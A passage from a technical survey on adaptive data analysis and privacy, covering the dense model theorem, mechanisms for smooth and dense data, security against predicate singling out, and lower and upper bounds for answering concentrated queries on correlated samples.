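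This remains true in a weaker form if an unknown filter keeps only half of the outputs. The guarantee comes from the Dense Model Theorem, which grew out of research on patterns in the prime numbers. According to *New Proofs of the Green-Tao-Ziegler Dense Model Theorem* (2008), every dense subset of a pseudorandom set has a dense model, meaning a set that makes up a similar share of the whole domain and on which every test in a given family has nearly the same average as on the subset. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) states the theorem using a condition that doesn't mention a model. Roughly, if no test's average on the data exceeds 1/λ times its average on the reference by more than a small error, then a dense model exists, though the difference between test averages on the model and on the data grows as λ shrinks.

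Limiting the analyst can therefore help an efficient mechanism, because the fewer queries an analyst can ask, the more distributions are pseudodense. Limiting computing time alone is not enough. Steinke and Ullman's analyst is efficient, but it uses the keys to write queries whose averages differ between real pairs and random ones. An analyst that starts without keys can also write such queries, because in the balanced attack it gets the public key from the mechanism's answers. A guarantee based on pseudodensity has to cover every query the analyst might ask after seeing any answers, and Huh leaves open the weakest sufficient condition.

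### The 2010 mechanism for smooth data

Hardt and Rothblum had already described an efficient version of private multiplicative weights for a similar class of data. They call a distribution smooth if no point has probability above a small limit ξ. This is the same as λ-density with λ = 1/(ξ·|X|) when the reference is the uniform distribution on the domain.

Their mechanism chooses a random set V of points from the domain at the start and keeps weights only for the points in V. For λ = 1/2, α = 0.1, a million queries and a 1% chance of failure, V needs about 15,000 points, even if the domain has 2^100 points.

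Such a small set is enough because it contains a good substitute for the data. Keeping each point x in V with probability D(x)/ξ would leave, on average, a share λ of the points, and those would be a random sample from D. By Hoeffding's inequality, their averages are close to the true averages for a million fixed queries. So some set of weights on V gives accurate answers, and the usual corrections move the weights towards it without the mechanism having to find the sampled points.

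The proof requires the queries to be independent of V, so it guarantees accuracy only for queries fixed in advance. An adaptive analyst might overfit V, just as they might overfit a sample. Huh's mechanism draws new points from the reference for every query, so there is no fixed set to overfit. The older mechanism, however, is differentially private on every dataset, smooth or not.

Hardt and Rothblum also introduced pseudo-smooth data and noted that the databases in the hardness results of the time were neither smooth nor pseudo-smooth. In *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) later proved error bounds for private answers on smooth and pseudo-smooth data. These bounds depend on the VC dimension of the set of queries, which is the largest number of points that the queries can divide into yeses and noes in every possible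 way. They don't grow with the number of queries or the size of the domain.

### A weaker form of privacy

The dense-data mechanism is not differentially private. It compares its guess with the exact sample average, so changing one record can change the result of the comparison and therefore the answer. Huh proved that the mechanism has a weaker property, security against predicate singling out.

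*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) developed this concept from a term in the European Union's data protection law. An attacker reads the published output and tries to write a description that fits exactly one person in the dataset. The attacker can do this by luck. In a dataset of 365 random people, "born on 15 March" has about a 37% chance of fitting exactly one person. The attack therefore counts as a success only if the attacker does much better than chance with a description that would rarely fit exactly one person by luck. Such descriptions are usually extremely specific.

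Differential privacy prevents such attacks, but a single exact count can also be secure against singling out without being differentially private. Cohen and Nissim also showed that, as with post hoc generalization, two outputs that are each secure can be insecure together.

Huh's proof again counts the possible records of corrections. Each record leads the attacker to one description that doesn't depend on the sample, so the attacker's chance of success is at most the number of records times the chance for a fixed description. The chance for a fixed description is negligible if it is extremely rare, or so common that it nearly always fits several people. But the proof allows for a huge number of records, about 10^1,888 even with only 100 queries, α = 1/2 and data that match the reference exactly. With these values, the bound guarantees no protection against a description that fits one person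 in a trillion. It becomes meaningful only as n grows while α and λ stay constant and the number of queries is at most polynomial in n.

### Correlated data

All these guarantees assume independent data points. Data from members of one household are not independent, and neither are repeated measurements of one patient. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) gives an example in which correlation makes even one query impossible to answer. In one population, the values in a sample are either all 1/2 or all 0, with equal probability. In another, they are either all 1/2 or all 1. If the sample is all 1/2s, no mechanism can determine whether the true average is 1/4 or 3/4, however large the sample.

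Some restriction is therefore necessary. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) limits how strongly the data points may depend on one another. In 2016, Raef Bassily and Yoav Freund had instead proposed allowing only concentrated queries, whose average on a fresh sample is almost always close to the true average. Plain sample averages are then accurate for queries fixed in advance, but the known efficient methods could answer only about n adaptive queries.

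Rapoport and colleagues proved that mechanisms which add independent noise to sample averages can't do better, up to a logarithmic factor. In their attack with n = 10,000, the domain consists of 100 groups of points. The sample consists of 100 copies of the j-th point from each group, where j is a secret number.

The analyst gives random marks of 0 or 1 to the points in the first group and 0 to all others. The sample average is either 0 or 0.01, and the true average lies between these values, so the query is about as concentrated as it would be for 10,000 independent points. But a single distinct point moves the average by 0.01 instead of 0.0001. The analyst scores the points as in the fingerprinting attacks, and the sample point in the group stands out after about 100² = n queries rather than n², ignoring the logarithmic factor. From that point the analyst learns j, and therefore the whole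 sample. The last query is 1 on the sample points and 0 elsewhere, so its sample average is 1 while its true average is close to 0.

Adding noise works for about n queries. To prove this, Rapoport and colleagues compare the real mechanism, which adds noise to the sample averages, with an imaginary one that adds the same noise to the true averages. The imaginary mechanism's answers do not depend on the sample, so with high probability the sample average of every query it receives is within about 1/√n of the true average. The two mechanisms' answers therefore differ by about 1/√n before the noise is added, and noise of constant size hides this difference for about n answers. For independent data, the noise only has to hide the effect of one point, which is 1/n, and it can do so for about n² answers.

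The lower bound covers only mechanisms that add noise to sample averages. In this attack every point of the domain is equally likely to appear, so a mechanism given this information could answer each query by averaging it over random points of the domain, without using its sample. Huh's counting argument uses independence only to apply Hoeffding's inequality, so it should extend to correlated samples if each point's distribution is dense in the reference and the queries are as sharply concentrated as that inequality requires.
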